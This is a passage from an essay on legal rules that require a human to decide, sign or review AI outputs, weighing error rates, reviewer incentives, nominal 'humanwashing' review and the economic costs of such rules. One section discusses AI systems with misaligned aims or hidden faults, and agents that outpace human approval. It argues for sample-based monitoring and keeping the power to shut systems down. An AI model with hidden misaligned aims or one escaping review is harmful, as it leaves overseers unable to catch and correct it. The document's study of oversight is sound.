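Another reply is to give up the premise that someone must be to blame. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) consider a bridge that collapses after rain so heavy that engineers expect it once in 300 years. If the engineer built the bridge to the proper standard, nobody is to blame, because a stronger one would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere. They call the required reliability the tolerance level. Regulators also set a tolerance level for medicines, and they can judge a drug only by its record across many patients,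 since one bad reaction proves little. They license drugs by type, but large structures one at a time. If they treated an AI engineer like a drug, they could approve the system once, and nobody would have to sign for each bridge.

Only people who reject tolerance levels need a human to blame, and that human must have real control over the decision. This points to a rule that requires a human to make the decision. Neither accepting nor rejecting tolerance levels supports requiring a signature from someone who couldn't have done anything differently.

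### Someone who can be questioned

Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, argues that a good decision depends on more than getting the right result. He draws on a comparison of two kinds of doctor in Plato's *Laws*. The slaves' doctor hurries from patient to patient, prescribes what he thinks best and explains nothing. The free citizens' doctor asks about the illness, teaches the patient about it and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees.

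According to the answerability argument, anyone subject to a serious decision deserves to know the reasons for it and must be able to question them. So someone must understand the decision and take responsibility for it. A program may not qualify because, as Posner objected, the reasons it gives may not be what determines its decisions.

According to Tasioulas, the law professor Eugene Volokh would let an AI judge decide cases if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. Volokh would "consider the output, not the method", so he would accept an AI judge that only conformed to the rules without being guided by them.

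Daniel Susskind has a stronger objection for people who do care about reasons. Machines may come to give clearer reasons than people do, and anyone who wanted human judges for their clear reasons would then have to prefer the machine. A doctor explaining a diagnosis, for example, will start with the textbook, but if pressed she will probably appeal to instinct or judgment. Judges' stated reasons also aren't always the real ones, as the war crimes experiment showed. Having a person explain the machine's recommendation may not help either, because, as Crootof and colleagues warn, a person who doesn't understand the basis for it is only making up an explanation afterwards.

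Court backlogs also matter, because someone who waits ten years for a human judge gets no decision and no reasons in the meantime. Tasioulas cites backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil.

The best reply is that answering for a decision involves more than explaining it. An official can admit that the decision was wrong, change it, and suffer for it if her reasons were bad. But a program could also have the power to reconsider, so only having something to lose remains distinctively human. The argument then depends on the same claims as the arguments from deterrence and responsibility. Tasioulas himself says that considerations like answerability do not show that AI can never properly replace a judge.

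Still, lawmakers can use answerability to determine when they need a person. Most people who get a loan never ask why, so a lender can meet the demand for answers with staff who understand its system and can overturn a result when someone complains. This is a deciding rule that applies only on request.

### Judgment by an equal

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue for human judgment on grounds other than skill. They expected the usual argument, that people catch errors machines miss, to weaken as the machines improved. They rely instead on role-reversibility, the principle that those who judge must themselves be liable to judgment, because in a democracy nobody judges others by right of being superior. A juror who convicts a man of theft could one day be on trial for theft in front of people like him. No court can try an AI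 system for theft or send it to prison, so an AI judge would rule over citizens without being one of them. In their view, the legal system will be ready for AI judges when AI systems can also be defendants.

Tasioulas makes a related point about solidarity. When one human judges another, both are rational creatures who have to work out how to live, and this connects them even if one sends the other to prison.

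Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, takes democratic equality just as seriously but argues that role-reversibility is only a means to other ends. If AI judges could achieve those ends in another way, democracy would require role-reversibility only when judges are human. For example, if the point is to keep judges from being cruel, a program designed not to be cruel might do as well.

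Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that automation can make people more equal. People who depend on an official's discretion may have to be polite even when the official is rude. A program that applies the same rule to everyone has no rank, and applicants don't have to flatter it. This works best where the rule is clear and the people who write the program are under democratic control. Otherwise applicants are still subject to a hierarchy but never meet the person at the top of it.

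In a later reply, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that reversible roles make mercy possible and that mercy could not be automated even in principle. Since a program could hand out shorter sentences, their claim must be that leniency counts as mercy only if it comes from someone who could have needed it.

But it is not obvious that courts should show mercy. Kant thought that sparing offenders was nearly always a grave injustice, and the war crimes experiment shows why he might have been right. The judges were lenient toward the sympathetic defendant, who might call this mercy, but the other defendant would see it as prejudice.

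Reciprocity comes closest of all the arguments to a purely process-based reason, because it doesn't depend on who decides better. It fits criminal juries very well and professional judges fairly well, but engineers hardly at all, since designing a bridge doesn't involve judging anyone. It also supports only a deciding rule, because a judge who adopts the AI's verdict without thinking makes no use of the humanity she may share with the defendant.

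### The power to refuse

The remaining argument for requiring a person is that an AI system can do well in every test and still fail later, because conditions change or because its aims were never quite what its designers intended. Thousands of copies of the same system may then fail in the same way. People can limit the damage only if they still have the authority to overrule the system and shut it down.

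The bad connections that caused the Hyatt Regency walkways to collapse were in one hotel. An AI system with the same blind spot might put the same connection into every hotel it designed, for years before the first walkway fell. If an AI system had the wrong aims, that would be harder to spot than a bad connection. *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)* reports a warning from Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, about "model drift", in which a model moves away from the values its designers tried to build in.

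The standard for judging mistakes can also change. Re and Solow-Niederman predict that AI in the courts will lead people to value moral discretion less and uniformity more, a shift from equitable justice towards "codified justice". If they are right, an AI judge's error rate might fall partly because lawyers had come to define errors as departures from what an AI would do. People who had stopped judging cases themselves would have trouble noticing that the definition had changed.

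Part of the argument is about legitimacy, because people obey courts more willingly when they accept the courts' right to decide. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Martin and Waldman in which decisions seemed less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered more. Stern, a judge in New South Wales, finds in *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm* (2024) that courts in most countries strongly believe AI should not replace judges' decisions, "at least for the present". This support for human judges could fade as people get used to AI, so it is a reason to move slowly but a weak reason to require a human permanently.

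People with the power to refuse would be wrong more often than the machine, so if they overruled it whenever they disagreed, they would mostly replace good decisions with bad ones. Instead of intervening in individual cases, they could check samples, compare the results with what the public wants, and stop the system if something looked badly wrong. This supports a presence rule in which a few people oversee a great many decisions, like the rules on trading programs.

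The argument is based on outcomes, so Susskind's reasoning implies that it must eventually fail. It would fail if people could show that a system's aims were sound and would stay sound. Better test scores alone would not refute it, because the worry is about what the tests leave out.

### A duty to automate

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, criticises lawmakers for being most likely to require a human where the stakes are highest, because that is also where human mistakes do the most harm. She proposes that when AI outperforms people, those affected should sometimes have a right to demand it, and organisations a duty to use it. She also thinks the law should forbid human intervention in some cases.

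Lobel proposes that lawmakers compare people and machines on performance, the ability to serve more people, openness about how they decide, how easily others can trace their failures, their prospects for improvement, and the rules on liability. In her view, lawmakers apply a double standard because they look for faults in AI and ignore the same faults in people, whose brains are also black boxes.

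Her main example is driving. California's legislature passed a bill in 2023 to require a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. The governor vetoed it, then vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024. Lobel supports the vetoes because she thinks the trucks are safer than human drivers and that an operator who could override them might make them less safe. She also says the bills' supporters mixed up two questions, whether the trucks were safe and what would happen to the state's 60,000 truckers.

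She cites a government estimate that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, but this is weak evidence. The estimate attributes each crash to the last thing that went wrong before it, which is usually something a driver did, and it doesn't account for the new crashes that automated drivers would cause. It also has the flaw that Elish found in accident reports, because it traces the cause no further than the person nearest the controls.

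Lobel has a better precedent in aviation. At high altitudes, aircraft may fly 1,000 feet above one another, half the old separation, only if they have accurate instruments and use an autopilot to hold their altitude. Lobel calls this a humans-out-of-the-loop rule. But two pilots are still in the cockpit and can disconnect the autopilot if it fails, and the captain still has final authority. A duty to automate one task can therefore exist alongside a requirement that accountable people oversee the whole flight.

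Lobel's argument is strong against people who want a human because they think humans are safer, but weaker against the argument from reciprocity. She treats patients who accept worse care in order to have a human doctor as irrational, and perhaps they are, but a defendant can want a human jury without being mistaken about error rates.

### One error where people make ten

Suppose qualified engineers working alone make one dangerous error in every 1,000 bridge designs, and an AI system makes one in 10,000. If each error costs $100 million in deaths and damage, the expected loss per design is $100,000 with the engineers and $10,000 with the AI. That difference is a very strong reason to let the AI do the design work, but it doesn't settle whether an engineer should still check it.

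At $100 an hour, her 20-hour check costs $2,000, which is worth paying if she catches more than a fifth of the AI's errors and adds none of her own. But if she introduces a dangerous error into one sound design in 5,000, she adds two errors for every 10,000 designs, while the AI made only one. If her pay rises fivefold, the check costs $10,000, and she would have to catch every error to break even. Deterrence therefore supports requiring her signature only if she finds errors reliably and rarely changes anything else. If the AI became ten times better again, even a perfect $2,000 check would cost twice what it saved.

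The other arguments do little to justify requiring the engineer to sign the design. The families of those who die in a rare collapse may still want someone to blame, but blaming her would be unjust if she couldn't have found the flaw. They deserve an explanation, but an investigator could provide one without anyone having signed the design.

Suppose that human judges decide 5,000 of 100,000 criminal cases wrongly each year, and an AI judge only 500. Requiring people to decide on their own would mean 4,500 more wrong verdicts a year, many of them against innocent people. Someone who believes in reciprocity for purely process-based reasons has to accept those extra errors, and would have to accept all 5,000 if the AI made none. The errors don't refute the argument, but they may make fewer people willing to defend it.

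A judge who sees the AI's answer first can still add errors. Suppose the AI is wrong in 500 cases and she departs from its answer in 1,000. At least 500 of her departures then replace a right verdict with a wrong one, so even if she corrected every mistake the AI made, she would make as many errors as the AI alone. She would do well to depart from it rarely, but the less often she does, the harder it is to say that she is deciding. This calculation counts an acquittal out of mercy as an error, though people who defend keeping a human judge would not.

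Deterrence adds little in court, because American judges are immune from lawsuits over their rulings. The responsibility argument still supports having a human who really decides, but following it would lead to as many extra wrong verdicts as following the reciprocity argument. The answerability argument supports having a human judge decide appeals, since many defendants would accept the AI's verdict and the judge would only need to hear the other cases.

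The power to refuse does best in this test. If the AI judge had a 1% chance each year of a hidden fault that made it wrong in half its cases, and nobody noticed the fault for a year, it would get 50,000 cases wrong, ten times as many as human judges do. That averages 500 extra errors a year over the long run, so the AI would still be far better than people. If people could stop it within a week, the fault would affect fewer than 1,000 verdicts and add about ten errors a year on average.

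They could notice the fault by reviewing 20 randomly chosen cases a week. At five hours per case, this would take 100 hours, the work of two or three judges. About ten of the 20 verdicts would be wrong, and even reviewers much less skilled than the AI should notice that, though they would miss a fault that affected only one rare kind of case. This presence rule would provide most of the protection of reviewing every case in about 1% of the time.

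Stopping the AI would leave more than 1,900 cases a week to decide, which would take about 240 human judges. If the court had kept only the two or three reviewers, it would have to either close or switch the faulty system back on.

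## What human review achieves when the machine is better

If AI does the work and the law still requires a person, that person will usually end up reviewing the machine's output. Suppose the machine gets 1 case in 100 wrong, and a reviewer catches half of its errors but also wrongly overturns 2% of its correct answers. In 100 cases, she removes half an error on average and adds 1.98 (2% of 99), so total errors rise from 1 to about 2.5. This happens even though she isn't especially careless, because the machine gets 99 cases right for every one it gets wrong.

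More generally, let p be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f. This is lower than p only if pc > (1 − p)f, which rearranges to p > f/(c + f). For this reviewer the threshold is 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8%. If the machine were wrong 10% of the time, she would cut the error rate to 6.8%. Once the machine's error rate falls below 3.8%, she adds more errors than she corrects. To improve on a machine that errs once in 100 cases, she would have to wrongly overturn fewer than 1 correct answer in 198. If it errs once in 1,000 cases, the limit is about 1 in 2,000.

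Even a conscientious reviewer will overturn correct answers because she disagrees with them. Suppose she would get 10% of yes-or-no cases wrong on her own, the machine gets 1% wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 108 cases in 1,000, and the machine will be right in 99 of those. Unless she has some way to pick out the nine in which she is right, such as information the machine lacked, she will make the fewest mistakes by always accepting the machine's answer, and then her review achieves nothing.

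This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad. If an engineer wrongly rejects a sound bridge design, the client usually loses only time and money, but a flaw she misses could kill people. The reviewer in the first example adds about four errors for each one she removes, so her review is still worthwhile if the errors she removes are more than four times as harmful as those she adds. If the machine errs once in 1,000 cases, they would have to be 40 times as harmful. Legislators can account for this difference by requiring review only of decisions where the machine's errors would do more harm, as Washington does for algorithmic decisions that would deny a health benefit.

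### Consultants, doctors and judges

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) highlights that the combination did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were in making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

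*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), a randomised trial at Yale, has since tested what happens as the models improve. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, such as revising a financial report, each with one of 13 language models or none. Experienced professionals graded the work from 0 to 7, and participants were paid double the $15 fee for a grade of 5 or more. On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52, while the best models working alone scored above 6. People with AI averaged about 4.35, whichever model they had. They improved the work of weak models, which scored around 3.5 alone, but made the work of strong ones worse. Newer models did save them time, about 8% for each year of progress.

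The participants did the tasks themselves with a chatbot's help and could ignore what it wrote, so they were not purely reviewers. Someone who receives a finished report and can only approve or reject it might do less damage. Merali writes in *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, a post about the trial, that the experiment can't explain why people lowered the quality. A reader objected that the flat result depended heavily on two outlying models. That is a fair criticism of the trend line, but it doesn't account for the gap between 4.35 and 6. Because writing a report is a creative task, the trial also suggests that the gains Vaccaro and colleagues found in such tasks may not last as models improve.

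Doctors have also gained little from using a machine that outperformed them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors.

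The most encouraging result comes from an experiment that Bauer cites as evidence against human oversight. In 2023, Wang and colleagues had 40 clinicians check 200 knee scans for a torn ligament. Each clinician read the scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without. Bauer quotes the finding that 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI came from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In these cases, clinicians had read the scan correctly on their own but got it wrong when the AI misled them.

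But they made few errors when they used the AI. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, while the AI alone was right in about 91% of cases. Even clinicians with no training in sports medicine, who were right only 79% of the time unaided, reached 95.5% with the AI. So reviewers who are less skilled than a machine can improve on it. These reviewers had the advantage of seeing each patient's medical history as well as the scans. They also saw how confident the AI was, which helped them judge when to distrust it.

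As a group, the clinicians corrected about two-thirds of the AI's errors and rejected fewer than 1% of its correct answers. If they kept catching the same share of its mistakes, then by the formula above they would keep helping until the AI's error rate fell from 9% to about 1%.

The best recent evidence on officials comes from bail hearings in a large city in the eastern US. Judges there see an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant, and often override it. They are supposed to release most people while keeping down the number who miss court or get arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests whether the overrides helped. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, but the court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so the paper estimates this from the more lenient judges'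 results. It then compares each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, so that leniency alone does not make a judge look worse.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% could have done better by overriding it at random. The 10% who beat the algorithm had about as much experience as the rest, so a court could not identify them by seniority, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and money, which the algorithm had no data on. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a violent crime while on release.

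*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judging, points out that the sample included only 62 judges, so the successful 10% are about six people. The algorithm was also a simple risk score, far less capable than current AI. Still, the study shows what the meta-analysis could not, that the value of an override depends heavily on who makes it. A law that gives every judge the same power to override will mostly empower the ones who make things worse.

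### Why attention fails

Most of the bail judges failed by overruling the machine too often, but reviewers can also fail by agreeing with it too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

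These figures don't apply directly to hospitals, because users would soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases. But ten correct answers were enough to produce the effect, and a reviewer working with a good machine will see thousands of them.

As the machine improves, the reviewer also has fewer errors to find. Someone who reviews 50 cases a day would encounter an error every two working days if the machine erred once in 100 cases, but every 200 working days if it erred once in 10,000. Human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that verifying highly accurate output can therefore cost more than verifying mediocre output. In the formula, c falls along with p, so the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and catches a smaller share of them.

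Reviewers also have their own reasons to agree with an algorithm's recommendation. The economist Albright compared bail hearings in which judges did and did not receive one. In borderline cases, recommendations of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. One explanation is that a judge who follows the algorithm can share the blame if the defendant commits a crime.

The pay needed to keep people checking also rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, according to research by Wharton School professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

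In a simplified example, a firm can see whether the final answer turns out to be right but not how hard the reviewer works. A careful check takes effort that she values at $10 and catches half of the machine's errors. If the machine errs once in 100 cases, checking raises the chance of a right answer from 99% to 99.5%. To make the check worth her effort, the firm has to pay a $2,000 bonus for each right answer, which means paying it in nearly every case. If the machine errs once in 1,000 cases, the bonus has to be $20,000.

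Punishment is cheaper. A $2,000 penalty for each wrong answer would give her the same incentive, and because wrong answers are rare, it would cost her only about $10 per case on average. This is an argument for making reviewers personally accountable. But the penalty must also grow as the machine improves, and eventually it exceeds anything she has to lose. If her licence were worth $1 million to her, the threat of losing it would be enough until the machine's error rate fell below 1 in 50,000. This assumes the licensing board discovers every error and revokes her licence for a single one, even though a careful check would have missed half of the errors. Professional pride may keep some reviewers checking without such incentives, but a legislature can't count on it.

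Newer AI systems called agents carry out long sequences of steps and often ask their users to approve steps along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they are approving. An agent can also produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them.

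Sometimes a reviewer cannot find an error by checking the output alone, however carefully she reads it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) discusses police forces that use general-purpose AI to summarise witness statements and intelligence. A face match is either right or wrong, but a summary can leave out the fact that mattered even if every sentence in it is accurate. A reviewer can discover the omission only by reading the original, which is the work the summary was supposed to save her.

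### One signature a minute

Nominal review is approval by a person who lacks the time, information, skill or authority to reach a different answer. Two American cases are extreme examples, in which the reviewer had the formal authority but not the time.

In many states a lender needs a court's permission to repossess a home, and it usually supports its request with an affidavit in which an employee swears to personal knowledge of the debt. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a team at GMAC Mortgage, testified to signing about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one every working minute. He had not checked most of the details, and he signed without the required notary present. When this became widely known in September 2010, GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states, and other large lenders soon admitted to similar problems. In 2012 five mortgage companies settled with the federal government and 49 states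 for $25 billion over these and other abuses.

Stephan's employer turned a signing rule into a formality without AI. The lenders maintained that most of the facts in the affidavits were correct, which may be why courts accepted them for so long. Lawyers for homeowners exposed the practice by questioning Stephan under oath.

Software played a larger part in the second case. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A program flagged claims in which the diagnosis was not on the list accepted for the test. A doctor could then reject them in batches without opening the patients' files, and one doctor denied about 60,000 in a month. Cigna disputed this account, saying that the system sped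 up payment for routine tests and that the patients had already received their treatment.

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, to mean advertising a human in the loop who has no evident effect on the result. In both cases the paperwork looked the same as it would have after a proper review. Counting the signatures would have been enough to expose them, as it would for an engineer who sealed 480 designs a day. But a doctor who spent five minutes on each claim and always agreed with the software would pass that test, and would still be in the moral crumple zone if something went wrong.

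### The missing junior loop

Even a reviewer with plenty of time needs to be able to recognize mistakes. People generally learn this by doing the work themselves, often badly at first. If AI takes over the work of junior staff, the profession may run out of senior staff who can check the AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) calls this the missing junior loop.

In their model, expertise is a stock that declines unless people replenish it. The amount of new expertise is proportional to E^γ × (W + σS)^(1 − γ), where E is time spent in education, W is time spent doing the work, and S is time spent practising in simulations. The fidelity of the simulations, σ, runs from 0 to 1, and γ measures how much of the skill comes from theory. Because the formula multiplies education by practice, neither can fully replace the other, and people with no practice gain no new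 expertise however long they study. If γ is one half, cutting practice from 1,600 hours a year to 400 halves the new expertise.

Simulations can fill the gap, but they take time and money. If an hour in a simulator teaches 80% as much as an hour of real work, replacing 1,600 hours of work takes 2,000 hours. Clients used to pay for the audits that junior auditors learned on, but nobody pays for a simulated audit. Catalini and colleagues also think AI could make simulations better than traditional training by generating cases to suit each learner. Their formula for how learning works is assumed rather than measured, but most professions already rely on a similar idea when they require years of supervised practice before granting a licence.

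Senior staff lose skill too. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of colonoscopies at several medical centres that had introduced AI to help spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. When working without the AI, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the drop.

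Organisations may let their staff's skills decline even if they see it coming. Gan and Gan model an organisation that relies on an automated checker and decides how much to spend on keeping its staff in practice. A better checker reduces the benefit of extra human skill while the checker works, so the organisation spends less on maintaining that skill. In their numerical example, an organisation with a very good checker catches 99.3% of errors when the checker is working, compared with 86.8% for one with a weaker checker. On the day the checker fails, the first organisation catches only 21.5% and the second catches 75%. The numbers are illustrative, and the first organisation closes most of the gap within ten periods by retraining, but it may have approved a lot of bad work by then.

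### What the remedies cost in human time

The easiest remedy is a warning, which takes minutes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that warnings reduce how much people absorb an AI's biases. But the clinicians in the knee-scan study had seen examples of the AI's mistakes and been told not to rely on it completely, and it still misled them, although they denied this in interviews afterwards.

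A firm can make errors less rare by planting some. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then tells the screener that the threat was not real. If one case in 20 is a plant, review takes about 5% more time, plus the time to prepare convincing fakes. Planted errors also weaken the contracting paradox, because the firm knows where they are. A reviewer who catches half of them will catch one plant per 40 cases on average, so a $400 bonus for each catch averages $10 per case, however good the machine is. The firm would have to penalise false alarms, or the reviewer could collect the bonus by flagging everything.

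The main weakness is that people can plant only the kinds of errors they can think of. If the machine is much more skilled than they are, its remaining mistakes may look different. Reviewers must also be free to act on what they find. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong and making sure their careers don't suffer if overriding the system slows their work.

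Minimum review times are simpler to enforce but much more expensive. If the law had required Cigna's doctors to spend five minutes on each denial, the 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours instead of 100, enough to keep about 75 doctors busy for the two months. The cost rises in proportion to the number of decisions, and the rule can't guarantee attention, since a doctor can leave a file open for five minutes without reading it.

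A stricter version would make the reviewer reach her own answer before she sees the machine's. This prevents anchoring, in which seeing a suggestion first sways a person's judgment. But it uses all the human time that AI was supposed to save. The design office with ten engineers would be back to 400 hours per bridge and 50 bridges a year. Somebody would also still have to decide which answer to accept when the two differ, and the machine is right in 99 of their 108 disagreements.

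Review is more useful when the machine can indicate which of its answers are doubtful. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, advises buyers to ask vendors whether a system can detect its own errors, not just how accurate it is. Suppose the machine that errs once in 100 cases flags 5% of its answers as doubtful, and these contain 80% of its errors. The error rate among the flagged answers is then 16%, above the 3.8% at which the original reviewer starts to help. If she reviews only those answers, she spends a twentieth of the time and total errors fall from 1 to about 0.7 per 100, whereas reviewing every answer more than doubled them.

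Withholding the machine's doubtful answers and leaving people to decide those cases alone is riskier. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study, found that withholding answers helped when the people were better than the machine, but that showing them all the answers was preferable when the machine was better.

Reviewing a random sample can show whether the machine is still working properly, though it doesn't correct errors outside the sample. If reviewers check n random cases and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. To confirm that a machine errs less than once in 100 cases, they need 300 cases without an error. To confirm less than once in 10,000, they need 30,000, or twice as many if they would notice only half of the errors. At an hour per case, 30,000 cases take 15 people a year. The amount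 of review needed grows with the standard the machine has to meet but not with the number of decisions it makes, so the same 15 people could vouch for a million decisions or a billion.

Both flagging and sampling leave most cases without a human reviewer. A law that requires a signature on every case rules out both methods, unless the signer may approve the unreviewed cases without reading them.

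Separate practice keeps people's skills from fading. Gan and Gan describe a rule of this kind in nuclear power. To stay active, a licensed US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Reviewers could spend some time working with the AI switched off, or on old cases whose answers are known. Gan and Gan also propose testing whether reviewers can still find errors unaided, because counting hours doesn't measure what anyone has learned.

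The reactor rule takes up to 240 hours a year for each operator, or 12% of a 2,000-hour working year. The total depends on how many people the organisation wants to keep ready, not on how much the machine produces. About 240 human judges could replace a faulty AI judge. Keeping them in practice at the reactor operators' rate would take fewer than 58,000 hours a year, compared with the 500,000 they would need to decide every case. The court would still have to find them other work for the remaining 88% of their time.

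## When a required human limits economic growth

An accountable-human requirement limits the whole economy only if the rest of output can't grow without more of the work reserved for humans. A shortage of bridge designs sealed by an engineer would matter a great deal if every new factory had to wait for a bridge, but hardly at all if people were just as happy with more films instead.

### When a tenth of the work stays human

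Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, mention laws that would keep AI out of courtrooms or hospitals without adequate human supervision. They call this an "artificial bottleneck", because AI could do the work but the law would stop it from fully taking over. How much such a bottleneck costs depends on the production function, the formula that turns inputs into total output. They use one that covers every task in the economy:

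Y = A × (∫ I_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Y is total output and A is the general level of productivity. The tasks lie along a line from 0 to 1, so a stretch of length 0.1 is a tenth of them, and i is a task's position on the line. I_i is the input into task i, which can come from people or machines. The integral adds up the contributions of all the tasks. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how well one task can substitute for another. At ρ = 1, more of any task is as good as more of any other. When ρ is below zero, the tasks are complements, so a shortage in one stretch of the line limits total output even if the other tasks have plenty of input.

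At ρ = −1, the formula works like a car's average speed over a journey. If a car that drives the whole route at 10 km/h could instead cover nine-tenths of it in no time, but still drove the last tenth at 10 km/h, its average would rise to 100 km/h and could go no higher unless it drove the last tenth faster.

Before AI, an economy in this model maximizes output by putting the same input, I, into every task, which gives an output of A × I. Suppose AI then makes all but a fraction f of the tasks nearly free. Because ρ is negative, a task with unlimited input adds nothing to the integral, which then depends only on the human tasks. Workers from the other tasks move into these, so each human task now gets I/f. Output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ). If a tenth of the tasks stay human and ρ = −1, the exponent is −2 and output rises 100-fold.

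This result assumes that workers can move into the remaining human tasks. If the law reserves those tasks for licensed people and nobody new can get a licence, each task gets only the input it had before, and the factor falls to f^(1/ρ), which is 10. The original factor of 100 was therefore the product of 10 from the free tasks and 10 from everyone moving into the human ones.

These two results are best read as the short-run and long-run effects of the same law. An engineer's licence takes years of supervised practice, so the number of licensed engineers is nearly fixed soon after AI takes over the other tasks. Over decades, displaced workers can qualify, and the ceiling rises from 10 towards 100. A profession that limits new licences would keep the ceiling near 10.

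Both results also depend on ρ. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is 0.5 when ρ = −1. Erdil and Besiroglu cite research that estimates the elasticity between capital and labour in the US at 0.45 to 0.87, which puts ρ between −1.2 and −0.14. They think only a ρ below about −2 would block a massive rise in output. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets σ at 0.3, which makes ρ about −2.3. At that value, with a tenth of the tasks left to humans, output could rise 27-fold if workers can move into those tasks but only 2.7-fold if they can't.

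The lower value of σ seems the better guide. Economy-wide estimates of how easily capital replaces labour also include the effect of firms automating tasks, so capital and labour appear easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. Jones and Tonetti note that the elasticity between capital and labour differs from the elasticity between tasks once firms can choose which tasks to automate.

Experience with computers also suggests that tasks are strong complements. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. Somebody still has to decide what to compute. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation from a later version of Jones's essay, in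 which GDP would rise by only 19% if cognitive labour made up half of the economy's inputs and AI replaced all of it. The formula for workers who can't move gives the same answer with f = 0.5 and σ = 0.2.

### When the human hours shrink

So far each reserved task has taken as much human time as before. If that time falls, the same licensed people can complete more of these tasks. Cutting a 20-hour check to one hour would raise the ceiling from 10 to 200.

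In practice, something else would run short first, because AI's contribution to the other tasks is finite. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that treating it as infinite can exaggerate the gains. If AI instead multiplies the input into nine-tenths of the tasks by 100, and the same licensed people complete g times as many of the remaining tenth as before, then at ρ = −1 output rises by a factor of 1/(0.1/g + 0.9/100).

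Under a presence rule, g stays at 1 and output rises about ninefold. Under a signing rule, cutting each check from 20 hours to one raises g to 20, and output rises 71-fold. If each check fell to 12 minutes, g would be 100 and output would rise 100-fold, the same increase as if AI had also taken over the reserved tasks.

Under the same signing rule, output can therefore rise ninefold or 71-fold, depending on whether the board requires 20 hours or accepts one. A deciding rule is likely to fall in between. If a judge still had to read the evidence herself but AI let her decide three times as many cases, g would be 3 and output would rise about 24-fold.

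No country reserves anywhere near a tenth of all tasks for accountable people, but in this formula even a small share greatly reduces the gain in output. If a presence rule covered just 1% of tasks, output would rise 50-fold instead of 100-fold. That result assumes every task is indispensable, which is hard to believe because an economy can do without greeting cards far more easily than without electricity.

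### Work that growth needs and work that it doesn't

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. For output to keep growing, bottleneck work must expand or become ever more valuable. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while the amount of that work and the value of doing a little more of it both stay bounded.

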